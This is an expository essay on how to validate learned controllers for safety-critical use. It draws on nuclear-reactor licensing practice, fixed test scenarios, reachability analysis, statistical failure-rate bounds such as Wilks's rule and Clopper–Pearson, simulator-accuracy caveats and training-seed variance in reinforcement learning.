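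The demand applies to learned controllers because they run on digital equipment. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues found that the US nuclear rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. They concluded that AI in a plant must meet the requirements for an instrumentation and control system, with details that depend on its function and safety class. At that time, plants used AI only in roles unrelated to safety.

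A frozen network can easily meet the repeatability part of the demand. It performs the same number of multiplications for every input, so its computing time hardly varies, and if the order of addition is fixed, its outputs for the same input match to the last bit. If a network keeps learning in service, the same sensor readings can produce different commands over time.

A frozen network will repeat a mistake exactly, but an engineer who reads its weights still can't predict what it will do with an untried input. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators address this in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They point out that engineering standards favour technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few unknown failure modes remain.

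The joint paper sorts uses of AI by the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms are an example of the most demanding combination, where people may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it. Either the AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must limit the damage when it doesn't. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC think failure in some uses may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify, although better verification methods may eventually change this.

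The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, is not binding either. It lists the industry's safety culture and regulators' readiness among the factors that will affect the move from research to working plants. As of August 2026, the binding American rule on emergency cooling still specified the 1971 decay-heat values.

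### Cars on a test track

Vehicle rules also use named pass-or-fail scenarios, but the runs are physical. In 2024, the road-safety agency NHTSA issued FMVSS No. 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. A tester drives towards a vehicle target or a pedestrian dummy, and the car must brake by itself and avoid contact.

Repeated runs on hardware can differ, so manufacturers benefit from a rule that tolerates some failed trials. A car that avoids contact in 95% of runs has a 70% chance of passing seven runs in a row (0.95^7), and a 99.6% chance if the rule allows up to two failures. For a car that avoids contact in only 70% of runs, the same change raises the chance of passing from 8% to 65%.

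A tolerant rule therefore makes a good car less likely to fail by chance, but it also lets many poor cars pass. Under a strict rule, the manufacturer bears the risk that a good car fails by chance. To have a 95% chance of passing seven runs in a row, a car needs a success rate of about 99.3% per run. Before the official test, the manufacturer can find out whether the car is that reliable only by running many more trials than the regulator will.

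### Reasons to prefer a fixed run

A fixed run gives a clear result because the calculated cladding temperature is either above the 2,200°F limit or it isn't. Nobody has to negotiate a confidence level or a sample size. The judgement is in the choice of scenario and assumptions, which a reviewer can read and dispute line by line.

Other people can also redo the analysis. The IAEA recommends that the plant's operator have it checked by people who took no part in it, preferably from a separate organisation. They should recalculate selected cases, typically the one with the smallest margin in each group, ideally using different software or at least their own model of the plant. This is a stronger test than a replay, because a replay with the developer's own files reproduces the developer's mistakes. If an independent model gives results in reasonable agreement, that is evidence that the mistakes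 are not there. Independent recalculation is practical only because there are few cases to recalculate.

Engineers can use a fixed run to measure the effect of a change, which software developers call regression testing. Appendix K contains an early example. Some older cooling models include a heat-transfer formula that can overestimate cooling under certain conditions. Plants whose models the regulator had already approved could keep the formula until changes or corrections to the model lowered the calculated peak temperature by a total of 50°F or more from its value on October 17, 1988. That rule makes sense only if the calculation gives the same answer when nothing has changed, because if the result varied by 50°F from run to run, nobody could tell when a plant had reached the threshold.

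When a fixed run fails, an engineer can also point to the moment when things went wrong. The IAEA expects the documentation to include a chronological account of the main events in the calculation, such as when the pipe breaks, the water level falls, the pumps start and the temperature peaks. A failure rate of 2% doesn't show the order of events, though an engineer can still study the individual failures behind it.

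These advantages are substantial, but a developer can abuse all of them by training the controller to pass the one run that counts. Even without abuse, regression testing is more complicated for learned controllers, because retraining a network may change which scenario is worst, whereas the physics that made a scenario the worst one usually still applies after engineers replace a pump. The old run still shows whether the new network does better or worse in that scenario, but the bounding premise needs a new argument.

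### When the worst case lies inside the range

As conditions get harsher, a learned controller's response may increase at some points and decrease at others. Suppose a simplified lander is pushed sideways at w metres per second, where w is between 0 and 10, and the controller fires one burst that removes u(w) of that speed. The remaining drift is r(w) = w − u(w), and the acceptance criterion is a drift of at most 1 metre per second.

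An engineer might design a controller that removes 95% of every push w. The drift is then 0.05w, which grows with the push, so the bounding case is the largest push, w = 10. The drift there is 0.5 and the controller passes, so this one run is enough to show that it also passes for every smaller push.

Now take a small neural network. Many networks are built from a simple function, written (x)₊, which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With four such units a network can compute

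u(w) = (w)₊ − 20(w − 6)₊ + 40(w − 6.2)₊ − 20(w − 6.4)₊

| Push w | Burst u(w) | Drift r(w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6.1 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 6.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 6.3 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The network removes every push completely, except in a narrow band around 6.2, where the drift reaches four times the limit. It fails for pushes between 6.05 and 6.35, which is 3% of the range. It leaves no drift in the supposed bounding case, so a regulator who compared the two controllers on that run would prefer the network, even though it is the more dangerous controller.

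Testing both ends of the range shows nothing about the band, whatever its width, and testing every whole number or every half doesn't help either. A hundred pushes drawn uniformly at random from the range would find the band about 95% of the time, but only 26% if it were ten times narrower.

I made up these weights, and a real network might be smoother. But training rewards the network for its behaviour on the pushes it meets, and very little prevents a dip between them. To rule out a dip, the developer has to give a reason that holds for this particular network.

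Conventional plants have such surprises too. The IAEA calls an abrupt change after a small variation in an input a *cliff-edge effect*, and asks analysts to show that foreseeable changes don't cause one. It also warns that varying one input at a time can mislead, because inputs can reinforce or offset each other when they change together. Analysts can use physics to work out where a reactor's cliff edges might be, for example where water starts to boil, and check those points with a few calculations. They have no comparable guide when they examine a network's weights.

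A limit on how steeply the drift changes with push can replace the missing physics. If the drift can change by at most K for each unit of push, and the developer tests at intervals of h, then the drift at an untested push can be at most Kh/2 above the drift at the nearest tested push. The network's true K is 20, so at intervals of 0.05 that margin is 0.5, and the developer can accept the network if every tested drift is 0.5 or less. The test takes 201 runs, and this network first fails at a push of 6.05.

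Developers seldom know the true K. A quick upper limit for this network is the sum of the sizes of the three steep terms, 20 + 40 + 20 = 80, which is four times too high and makes the grid four times finer. Extra inputs add far more runs. With 201 points along each of two inputs the grid has about 40,000 runs, and with eight inputs it has more than 10^18.

A developer can also avoid the problem by building the network from units like the ones above and allowing no negative weights. This makes the controller monotone, meaning that its output always moves in one direction as an input increases. The craft's response may still not be monotone, because a stronger command can arrive at the wrong moment and make the landing worse. It is more reliable to assume the controller will issue the worst commands the actuators can carry out, provided that a simpler system can handle them. The lander has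 no such system, so it crashes if its controller fires the wrong engine near the ground.

### From one trajectory to a set

Reachability analysis addresses the bounding premise directly by calculating with all possible starting states at once, instead of picking one and arguing that it is the worst. Let R₀ be the set of possible starting states. From each set Rₜ, the analysis computes a set Rₜ₊₁ that contains every state the craft could reach one step later, from any state in Rₜ and under any permitted disturbance. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, every trajectory is safe for the time steps the calculation covers. The result is deterministic, anyone can recompute it, and it doesn't depend on the outcome being monotone.

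The small network shows both the power and the difficulty. The simplest method calculates with ranges. For pushes from 0 to 10, the three steep units can output 0 to 4, 0 to 3.8 and 0 to 3.6, so the drift

r(w) = 20(w − 6)₊ − 40(w − 6.2)₊ + 20(w − 6.4)₊

lies between −40 × 3.8 = −152 and 20 × 4 + 20 × 3.6 = 152. This is true but useless, since the real drift lies between 0 and 4. The method has forgotten that all three units see the same push, so their outputs largely cancel.

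A better method splits the range of w at the points where the units switch on. Below 6, all three units are off and the drift is 0. Between 6 and 6.2, the drift is 20(w − 6), which rises to 4. It falls back to 0 between 6.2 and 6.4, and above 6.4 the three terms cancel exactly, so it stays at 0. These four short calculations are certain to find the failure, and on a sound network they would prove there is none.

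With one input and three switches there are only four pieces. A network with many inputs and n such units can have up to 2^n on-off combinations, or about 3 × 10^38 for 128 units. Most combinations never occur, and good software skips many of them, but for larger networks it has to merge pieces and accept sets that are too big, and the excess carries into the next step. If the sets widen by 5% a step, a starting range of 10 centimetres grows to about 13 metres after 100 steps, or five seconds of the lander's flight. The analysis may then report a possible crash that no real trajectory contains. Such an inconclusive result doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, but it can't support an approval either. A controller that works from camera images is even harder to analyse, because someone first has to describe mathematically the set of all images it might receive.

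Even a successful analysis replaces only the bounding premise. The sets come from equations for the craft, and if those equations are too optimistic, the proof doesn't apply to the real craft. Somebody still has to choose the starting set and the permitted disturbances, and the proof doesn't cover a gust outside the permitted range. The calculation usually treats numbers as exact while the installed computer rounds them, so a result with a very small margin may not hold on the real machine. If the developer retrains the network, the analysis has to start again from R₀.

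## Bounding the failure rate of one frozen controller

Fine grids and reachability analysis both search for the worst case, and both become unmanageable when a network has many inputs. A statistical test addresses the easier problem of how often the controller fails. The tester freezes the controller, draws a new evaluation seed for each rollout and counts the failures. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has or how jagged its response is, but the results don't support any claim about the worst case.

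### From clean runs to an upper bound

Suppose the lander flies n times, each time with a fresh random push and wind, and never fails. As in the earlier example of a hundred landings, a lander that fails a share p of such flights has a chance of (1 − p)^n of this clean record. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 5.03% for n = 58 and 4.95% for n = 59, so at least 59 clean runs are needed to rule out a failure rate of 5%. For n = 299, the bound is just under 1%. The bound p is roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

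| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, but lowering the bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Simulating three million flights at one per second takes 35 days. A physical robot that completes one trial a minute would need almost six years of continuous operation to run as many trials.

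The 95% confidence level means that a lander with a true failure rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. It doesn't mean that a lander that passes is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 5%. That probability also depends on how likely the lander was to be good before the test. If a developer submits a hundred landers that each fail on 5% of flights, at least one will almost certainly pass.

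A controller can pass the test and still have a narrow band of failures. The small network with such a band fails on 3% of pushes, so if the pushes are uniformly distributed, it has a 17% chance of passing a 59-run test. Such a pass would be correct, because the test is for a failure rate below 5%. A regulator who finds the band unacceptable has to require a lower rate.

### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the tester considers the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. The upper bound is the largest q for which

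Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i) ≥ 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the formula reduces to the one for clean runs. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. After 100 flights it is 3.0% with no failures, 4.7% with one, 6.2% with two and 10.2% with five. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, and for two failures in 100 flights it runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. A safety argument normally needs only the upper end, so the one-sided version is the better choice.

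Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove that the one-sided bound holds at the stated confidence for any number of runs. They point out that several popular alternatives carry no such guarantee. One of these, the Wald interval, is the textbook formula

observed rate ± 1.96 · √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

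The normal-approximation (Wald) interval has zero width when the observed failure rate is zero. Its upper limit is therefore zero after a clean record of any length, so a single successful flight would wrongly imply that the lander never fails.

Good controllers often fail a test that allows no failures. A lander that fails 1% of flights has one fifth of the failure rate that a 5% requirement allows, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. The developer can improve these odds by flying more and allowing some failures. In each row of the next table, a lander that fails 5% of flights has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing.

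| Flights | Failures allowed | Chance that a lander with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

In the braking example, allowing two failures in the same seven runs let many more poor cars pass. Here the rows that allow more failures also require more flights, so the regulator's risk stays the same while the developer's falls. This works only if the tester picks the row before the first flight, because moving down the table after each failure gives a bad lander several chances to pass.

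### Wilks's rule for temperatures

A reactor calculation produces a temperature, rather than a success or failure as a lander's run does. Nuclear analysts usually set the number of runs with a formula from a 1942 paper by the statistician S. S. Wilks (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011, *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*).

Let T95 be the peak temperature that 95% of runs stay below. Its value is unknown, but each independent run has a 95% chance of staying below it. The hottest of n runs is below T95 only if every run is, which has probability 0.95^n, or 4.8% for n = 59. So with at least 95% confidence, the hottest of 59 runs is at or above T95. Its peak temperature is therefore a *95/95 bound*, meaning a limit that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of outcomes stay within.

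This is the same calculation as for clean runs. If "failure" means a temperature above T95, the failure rate is 5% by definition, and 0.95^59 is the chance of 59 clean runs. The two tests also give the same result, because the hottest of 59 peaks is below the limit exactly when none of the 59 exceeds it. But the hottest peak also shows whether the runs stayed below the limit by one degree or by 400, which a count of failures can't show.

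The same reasoning applies to lower-ranked runs. The second-hottest of 93 runs is a 95/95 bound, and so is the third-hottest of 124. These run counts match the lander's table because using the second-hottest run as the bound is equivalent to allowing one failure.

The bound varies less with more runs. The hottest of 59 runs falls on average at about the 98.3rd percentile of the temperature distribution, but it can easily fall anywhere between the 95th and the 99.9th. The ninth-hottest of 300 runs is also a 95/95 bound, and it averages about the 97th percentile. Doing 300 runs is therefore worthwhile for a plant close to its limit. Glaeser and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 runs instead of 59, particularly when the bound approaches the regulatory limit.

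Wilks's rule needs 59 runs no matter how many inputs are uncertain. However, it allows one outcome in twenty to be arbitrarily bad, whereas a fine grid covers every point in the range.

The formula requires independent draws. Some analysts prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice. This spreads the runs more evenly, but the draws depend on each other, so the chance of n cool runs is no longer 0.95^n. Glaeser and colleagues recommend simple random sampling for this reason.

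Simulations that crash cause a subtler problem. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an analyst who starts 100 runs, of which four stop with a software error. The analyst can't report the second-hottest of the remaining 96 as a 95/95 bound, even though 96 exceeds the 93 runs needed, because the four lost runs may have been the hottest. The analyst should repair them or else assume that they were the four hottest. The hottest surviving run then ranks fifth overall, and the fifth-hottest run is a 95/95 bound only if there are at least 181 runs.

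The same problem arises with learned controllers. A physics engine is more likely to break down when a craft tumbles or hits something at speed, so a tester who discards broken episodes may be discarding the craft's crashes. Each broken episode should count as a failure unless the tester can show otherwise.

### How reactor licensing came to accept realistic calculations

*Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (NRC, 1989), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.157, gives the NRC's reasons for allowing realistic calculations alongside the conservative ones of Appendix K. Research after 1974 had shown that Appendix K calculations gave cladding temperatures far above what engineers would expect in a real accident. Limits based on these temperatures restricted how some plants could operate, and the NRC concluded that it could relax them without harming safety.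 It also thought that, because of Appendix K, engineers were working on calculations with assumptions they knew to be unphysical instead of on questions that mattered for safety.

From 1983, an interim policy let plants use many realistic methods as long as they kept the legally required features of Appendix K. The 1988 amendment dropped that condition for applicants who could show a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

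The guide interprets "high probability" as 95%, mainly because this was standard practice in similar calculations. It doesn't call for a 95/95 bound. An applicant may choose and justify a probability distribution for the peak temperature, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and treat these estimates as exact. For a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The guide suggests using two, which corresponds to 97.7%, to allow for uncertainty about the distribution. Wilks's rule needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, but it has to allow for an unlucky sample, so the second 95 in a 95/95 bound is a confidence level.

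The guide also keeps the fixed scenario, including the spectrum of break sizes and the single-failure assumption. The applicant needs to do the full uncertainty calculation only for the worst break, if they can show that that break's uncertainty covers the other breaks too. So the random draws happen within a bounding case, and the resulting 95% applies to that accident.

Five per cent of outcomes above the limit may be tolerable when the calculation starts from the complete rupture of a reactor's largest pipe, which operators expect never to see. A lander with the same failure rate would crash on one in twenty ordinary flights. The 95/95 standard's respectable history therefore doesn't justify accepting a 5% failure rate from a controller in daily service.

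### Fourteen analyses of one accident

Between 2004 and 2010, an OECD programme called BEMUSE had several teams of reactor analysts independently calculate the same accidents. Nearly all the teams used Wilks's rule. Ten teams submitted uncertainty bands for a test at LOFT, an experimental facility with a real nuclear core. Experimenters had simulated a large pipe break there and measured the temperatures. The cladding heated up twice, so the teams had two temperature peaks to predict.

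Glaeser and colleagues report that the teams' 95/95 upper bounds differed by up to 150 K for the first peak and up to 200 K for the second. The teams' bands, measured from lower to upper bound, were 138 to 471 K wide for the first peak and 127 to 599 K wide for the second. One team's band missed the measured first peak because its lower bound was too high, which is harmless for safety. Another team's upper bound was below the measured second peak, which is the dangerous kind of error.

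The teams did worse at predicting when the emergency water tanks would start to empty into the reactor. Four of the ten upper bounds were too low. All ten teams faced the same single measurement, which may have been unusual, so this isn't a 40% error rate. But the misses are harder to excuse because the teams had already compared their basic calculations with the test data in an earlier phase.

For the second accident, a large break at the Zion nuclear plant in Illinois, the organisers tried to reduce the disagreement by giving the teams a common list of about 20 uncertain inputs, with a range and a distribution for each. Every team that used Wilks's rule ran at least 93 calculations, and one ran 300. The range shared by all fourteen peak-temperature bands was still only 17 K wide, from 1,221 to 1,238 K. This was partly because the teams' single best calculations, before any random variation,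 already differed by up to 141 K. Three teams also varied only the inputs on the common list and left out the uncertainty in the physical models.

Glaeser and colleagues consider the methods mature enough for licensing and blame the way teams applied them. Some analysts had chosen ranges that were too narrow, relying on their own judgement instead of comparisons with experiments. Glaeser and colleagues also point out, rightly, that fixed conservative calculations vary from one analyst to the next. Still, "95/95" accounts only for the uncertainty from random sampling, not for the whole analysis. In BEMUSE, the choices analysts made before sampling could shift the bound by as much as 200 K, and more runs would not have corrected them.

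### The same bounds for robots and landers

Vincent and colleagues apply this kind of statistics to robot controllers. They treat each rollout as one random number, the total cost of the trajectory, and the simulator as an elaborate random-number generator. It then makes no difference how complicated the robot or its controller is. Besides the failure probability, they bound three summaries of the cost:

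- *Expected cost* is the average over all rollouts.
- *Value at risk* is a percentile, such as the cost that 95% of rollouts don't exceed. Its bound is Wilks's rule in a more general form.
- *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the rollouts beyond that percentile, so it measures how bad the bad cases are.

The two averages need something that the percentile doesn't, namely a known ceiling on the cost. Without one, an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be costly enough to raise the average to any level. With n rollouts and 95% confidence, the bound on expected cost moves a share

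ε = √(−ln 0.05 / (2n))

of the probability from the cheapest rollouts to the ceiling. For 100 rollouts ε is 12%. If every rollout costs 10 and the ceiling is 100, the bound on the average is 21, and it takes 10,000 rollouts to bring it down to 11. The conditional value at risk for the worst 5% needs at least 600 rollouts before the formula gives anything better than the ceiling, compared with 59 for the percentile itself. It takes ten times as much testing to learn how bad the worst outcomes are as to learn where they begin.

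Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They computed each bound 1,000 times at 80% confidence, using a fresh set of 100 rollouts each time, and the bounds held at least 80% of the time. The controllers were fixed lists of motor commands, not neural networks, and only the starting state was random. This hardly affects the mathematics, which doesn't depend on how the controller works, but it means the experiments offer little evidence about how trained networks fail.

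Their more practical result concerns choosing between controllers. Suppose a developer trains 20 landers, computes a 95% bound for each, and installs the one with the lowest bound. Even if all 20 are equally good, some will have lucky flights, and the developer will tend to pick one of those. In the worst case the chosen bound is valid with a probability of only 0.95^20, or 36%. To restore 95%, each bound needs an error rate of

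1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.26%

and the number of clean flights needed per lander rises from 59 to 117. Using the same evaluation seeds for all 20 doesn't avoid the correction. In an experiment with a simulated robot hand that turned an egg, Vincent and colleagues chose the best of 20 motion plans after 30 trials of each. The uncorrected bound held less often than its nominal 80%, while the corrected one met its target.

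The developer can avoid this problem with less work by picking the best lander by any method and then flying it 59 more times with fresh seeds. The bound uses only the new flights, so luck in the earlier ones can't distort it.

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) calculate the probability that a particular controller lands safely at least 95% of the time, which the 95% bound does not provide. They start by treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and update this after each simulated landing. After at least 30 landings, they approve the controller if the probability that it meets the 95% requirement has reached 95%, reject it if that probability has dropped to 5%, and otherwise continue testing, up to 100 landings.

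The twelve frozen controllers tested were saved at various stages of training with two standard algorithms (PPO and SAC). Nine were rejected, most of them after 30 landings. One PPO controller landed safely 95.7% of the time, which is above the requirement, but the probability that it met the requirement was 57%, so it stayed undecided. A SAC controller with 99% success had a 96% probability of meeting the requirement and passed. More training didn't always help. Between seven and eight million training steps, the PPO controller's success rate fell from 94.1% to 87.2%, so a bound for one saved version is weak evidence about the next.

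When there are no failures, the Bayesian rule and the classical bound require almost the same number of landings. After n clean landings, the probability that the controller is good enough is 1 − 0.95^(n + 1), which reaches 95% at 58 landings, compared with 59 under the classical bound. The starting assumption has the same effect as one extra clean landing. A developer who began with a more favourable assumption would need fewer landings, so a regulator would want to choose the assumption.

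Under the study's stated rule, a controller can pass after 58 clean landings, or after 92 with one failure, so the reported approval after 74 is hard to explain. The rule also checks the result after every landing, which gives a bad controller more than one chance to pass. A lander that fails 5% of the time would pass about 8% of tests, not 5%. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they haven't measured how often their rule approves bad controllers, that their two-dimensional simulator is much simpler than a real aircraft, that they assume independent landings, and that the result holds only for the conditions they chose to simulate.

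### What the bound takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the draws are independent, that they come from the right distribution of conditions, and that the simulator behaves like the real craft.

A hundred replays count as one observation, and weaker forms of dependence can also invalidate a bound without showing up in the results. Suppose a tester draws six winds at random and flies ten landings in each, with no failures in 60 flights. The formula gives an upper bound of 4.9%. But if the wind alone determines whether the lander crashes, the tester has made only six independent observations, and the bound is 39%. The tester can avoid this error by drawing every condition afresh for each flight, or by counting winds instead of flights.

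Even with independent draws, a failure rate belongs to a controller together with a distribution of conditions. Suppose the lander fails 0.5% of landings in calm air and 20% in gusts. If 2% of the test flights are gusty, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.9%

At a site where 20% of flights are gusty, the same controller fails 4.4% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but only the second applies to that site. A tester who doesn't know the mix of calm and gusty flights can test the two conditions separately. With 59 clean landings in calm air and 59 in gusts, the 5% bound holds for every mix, because an overall failure rate above 5% would require a rate above 5% in at least one condition.

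Simulator accuracy is the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy. Vincent and colleagues show that if the real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most α, the tester can allow for the discrepancy by adding α to the bound. With α at two percentage points, 59 failure-free simulated flights support a real bound of 7%, and 99 support a bound of 5%. If the tester ignores a two-point discrepancy, a controller with a real failure rate of 5% has a 17% chance of passing the 59-flight test, rather than the intended 5%.

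When α is five points or more, no number of simulated flights can establish a 5% bound. For a target of one in a million, α must be smaller than one in a million. Vincent and colleagues suggest estimating α from past experience or real trajectories. But if the simulated failure rate is close to zero, α nearly equals the real failure rate, and measuring it to one part in a million takes millions of real flights. Three million failure-free simulations are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, unless there is another strong reason to trust the simulator. The tester can also run the trials on the physical machine, where the same formulas apply without α, but only a few hundred runs may be practical.

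Finally, a bound covers only conditions that the tester could have drawn. If the simulated wind never exceeds 10 metres per second, the result provides no information about wind at 12 metres per second, however many runs are added. Suppose that one real landing in a thousand involves a condition missing from the simulator, such as ice on a sensor, and that the lander always crashes in that condition. Its real failure rate is then at least one in a thousand, even if three million simulated landings without a crash have put the bound at one in a million.

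Simulating the ice at its true frequency is unlikely to show how the lander handles it. A condition that occurs once in a thousand flights has a 94% chance of never appearing in 59 draws. The clean result is still consistent with the 5% bound, which allows for a failure that rare. The tester has to add ice to the simulated sensor deliberately to find out how the lander responds.

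## What statistics over training seeds measure

A failure-rate bound belongs to one frozen controller. If the developer trains the lander again with a new seed, the bound doesn't carry over, and the new lander may fly well or crash. The developer can find out how much depends on the training seed only by training repeatedly:

1. Train S controllers with the same code, data and settings, and change only the training seed.
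2. Freeze each controller and test it on E episodes.
3. Compute one number per controller, such as its average score or failure rate.
4. Summarise the S numbers, usually as a mean with an interval around it.

The result describes the training method, because the S controllers are a sample of all the controllers that the method could produce.

### More episodes or more controllers

Let σ_train be the standard deviation of the controllers' true average scores, and σ_test the standard deviation of one controller's scores from episode to episode. Then

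variance of the mean = σ_train²/S + σ_test²/(S·E)

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose that landers from one training method differ by 8 points (σ_train), and that one lander's score varies by 30 points between flights (σ_test). The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then as follows:

| Landers | Flights per lander | Total flights | Standard error of the mean |
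|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.2 points |

With five landers, a hundred times as many flights lower the standard error from 3.8 to 3.6 points, and no amount of testing can bring it below √(64/5) = 3.58. Twenty landers with 25 flights each give a much better estimate with no more flights than the first row. But they need four times as many training runs, and training usually costs more than testing, so developers are tempted to add flights instead.

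### Why 1,000 episodes can be worth 92

Ten landers flown 100 times each give 1,000 flights, but not 1,000 independent trials of the training method, because a flaw in one lander's controller is present in all 100 of its flights.

The correlation between two flights of the same lander is

ρ = σ_train² / (σ_train² + σ_test²)

As with correlated repeats of one run, the tester has to divide the number of flights by a factor, which statisticians call the *design effect*. With m flights per lander it is

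design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ρ = 0.1 and m = 100, this is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 flights are equivalent to 1,000 / 10.9 ≈ 92 independent ones. Adding more flights per lander hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent flights can never exceed S/ρ, which is 10 / 0.1 = 100 here. The landers in the table have ρ = 64/964, or about 0.07, so their 1,000 flights are equivalent to about 132 independent ones.

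If none of the 1,000 flights fails, a tester who treats them as independent will report an upper bound of 0.3% on the method's failure rate. With 92 effective flights, the bound is roughly 3.2%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a record without any failures, so they have to assume a value. In the worst case, each lander either always fails or never does, so the tester has only ten observations and the bound is 26%.

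None of this affects a test of one frozen lander. Its training seed is fixed, so 1,000 flights with fresh conditions are 1,000 independent trials of that lander. They can be a large sample for the rate claim but a small one for the method claim, because they cover only one training seed.

### How researchers came to count seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms. A researcher who compared a new method with an old one over five seeds each could therefore have reported an improvement that was due only to chance.

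In the same year Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied power analysis, which estimates how many seeds a comparison needs before anyone runs it. A common approximation for two methods with n controllers each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2V/δ²

where V is the variance of one controller's measured score and δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the landers with 100 flights each, V = 8² + 30²/100 = 73. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes 12 landers per method, and 5 points takes 46.

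Few laboratories can train each method 46 times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for summary statistics that work with only a few runs. They trained published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games to see how much results from a few runs differed from results over all 100. They recommended reporting the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, with *bootstrap* intervals. To bootstrap a mean over ten controllers, an analyst draws ten scores at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval.

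Both tools can miss rare poor controllers, which matters for safety. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation problem, about 5% of the runs ended with a very poor controller. The probability that ten runs include none of these is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The bootstrap can't correct for this, because if all ten controllers in the sample are good, every resample contains only good controllers. In their example, four of the interval methods they compared gave overly optimistic ranges that missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. A developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poor controller, by the same calculation that gives 59 clean flights.

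The interquartile mean discards such controllers even when the sample contains them. Patterson and colleagues think it works best across a collection of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise dominate the average. For a single task, they object that dropping the failed runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings, and they are clearly right when the failed run is a crash.

They also repeated a well-known comparison on a simulated running robot with 30 seeds instead of the original five. At first, SAC, the newer algorithm, had a lower average than in the original paper. The averages matched after they added 10,000 steps of random exploration, which were in the original code but not in the paper. The spread between runs was still noticeably wider than in the original.

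### Separating training noise from testing noise

A measured difference between two controllers can come from training or from an imprecise test, and the two need different remedies. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured both in *Memory or a Clock?*, using a small grid world where a network has to pick up a red ball within 32 steps. The study trained a network with memory (an LSTM) and one without, each with the same 30 seeds. It then tested each of the 60 trained networks three more times on the same 64 maps, with new random draws for the networks' actions.

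With M maps and R evaluations per map, the variance of a method's mean score has four terms:

σ_seed²/S + σ_seed×map²/(S·M) + σ_noise²/(S·M·R) + σ_map²/M

The second term arises because networks differ in which maps they perform well on. The last term reflects how hard the chosen maps are, and it counts only if the claim extends to new maps.

For the final success rate, testing noise made up 25% of the variance in the gap between the two architectures. Evaluating each seed three times instead of once therefore reduces the variance to 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 83% of its former value. This lowers the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point gap only from 43 to 36. Detecting a ten-point gap takes 11 seeds with a single evaluation each.

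The findings differ when each network's result is a yes or a no. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as "acquired" once a network had reached a set success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive checks during training. Testing noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this result, and replaying the saved networks changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of networks that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 with three evaluations each.

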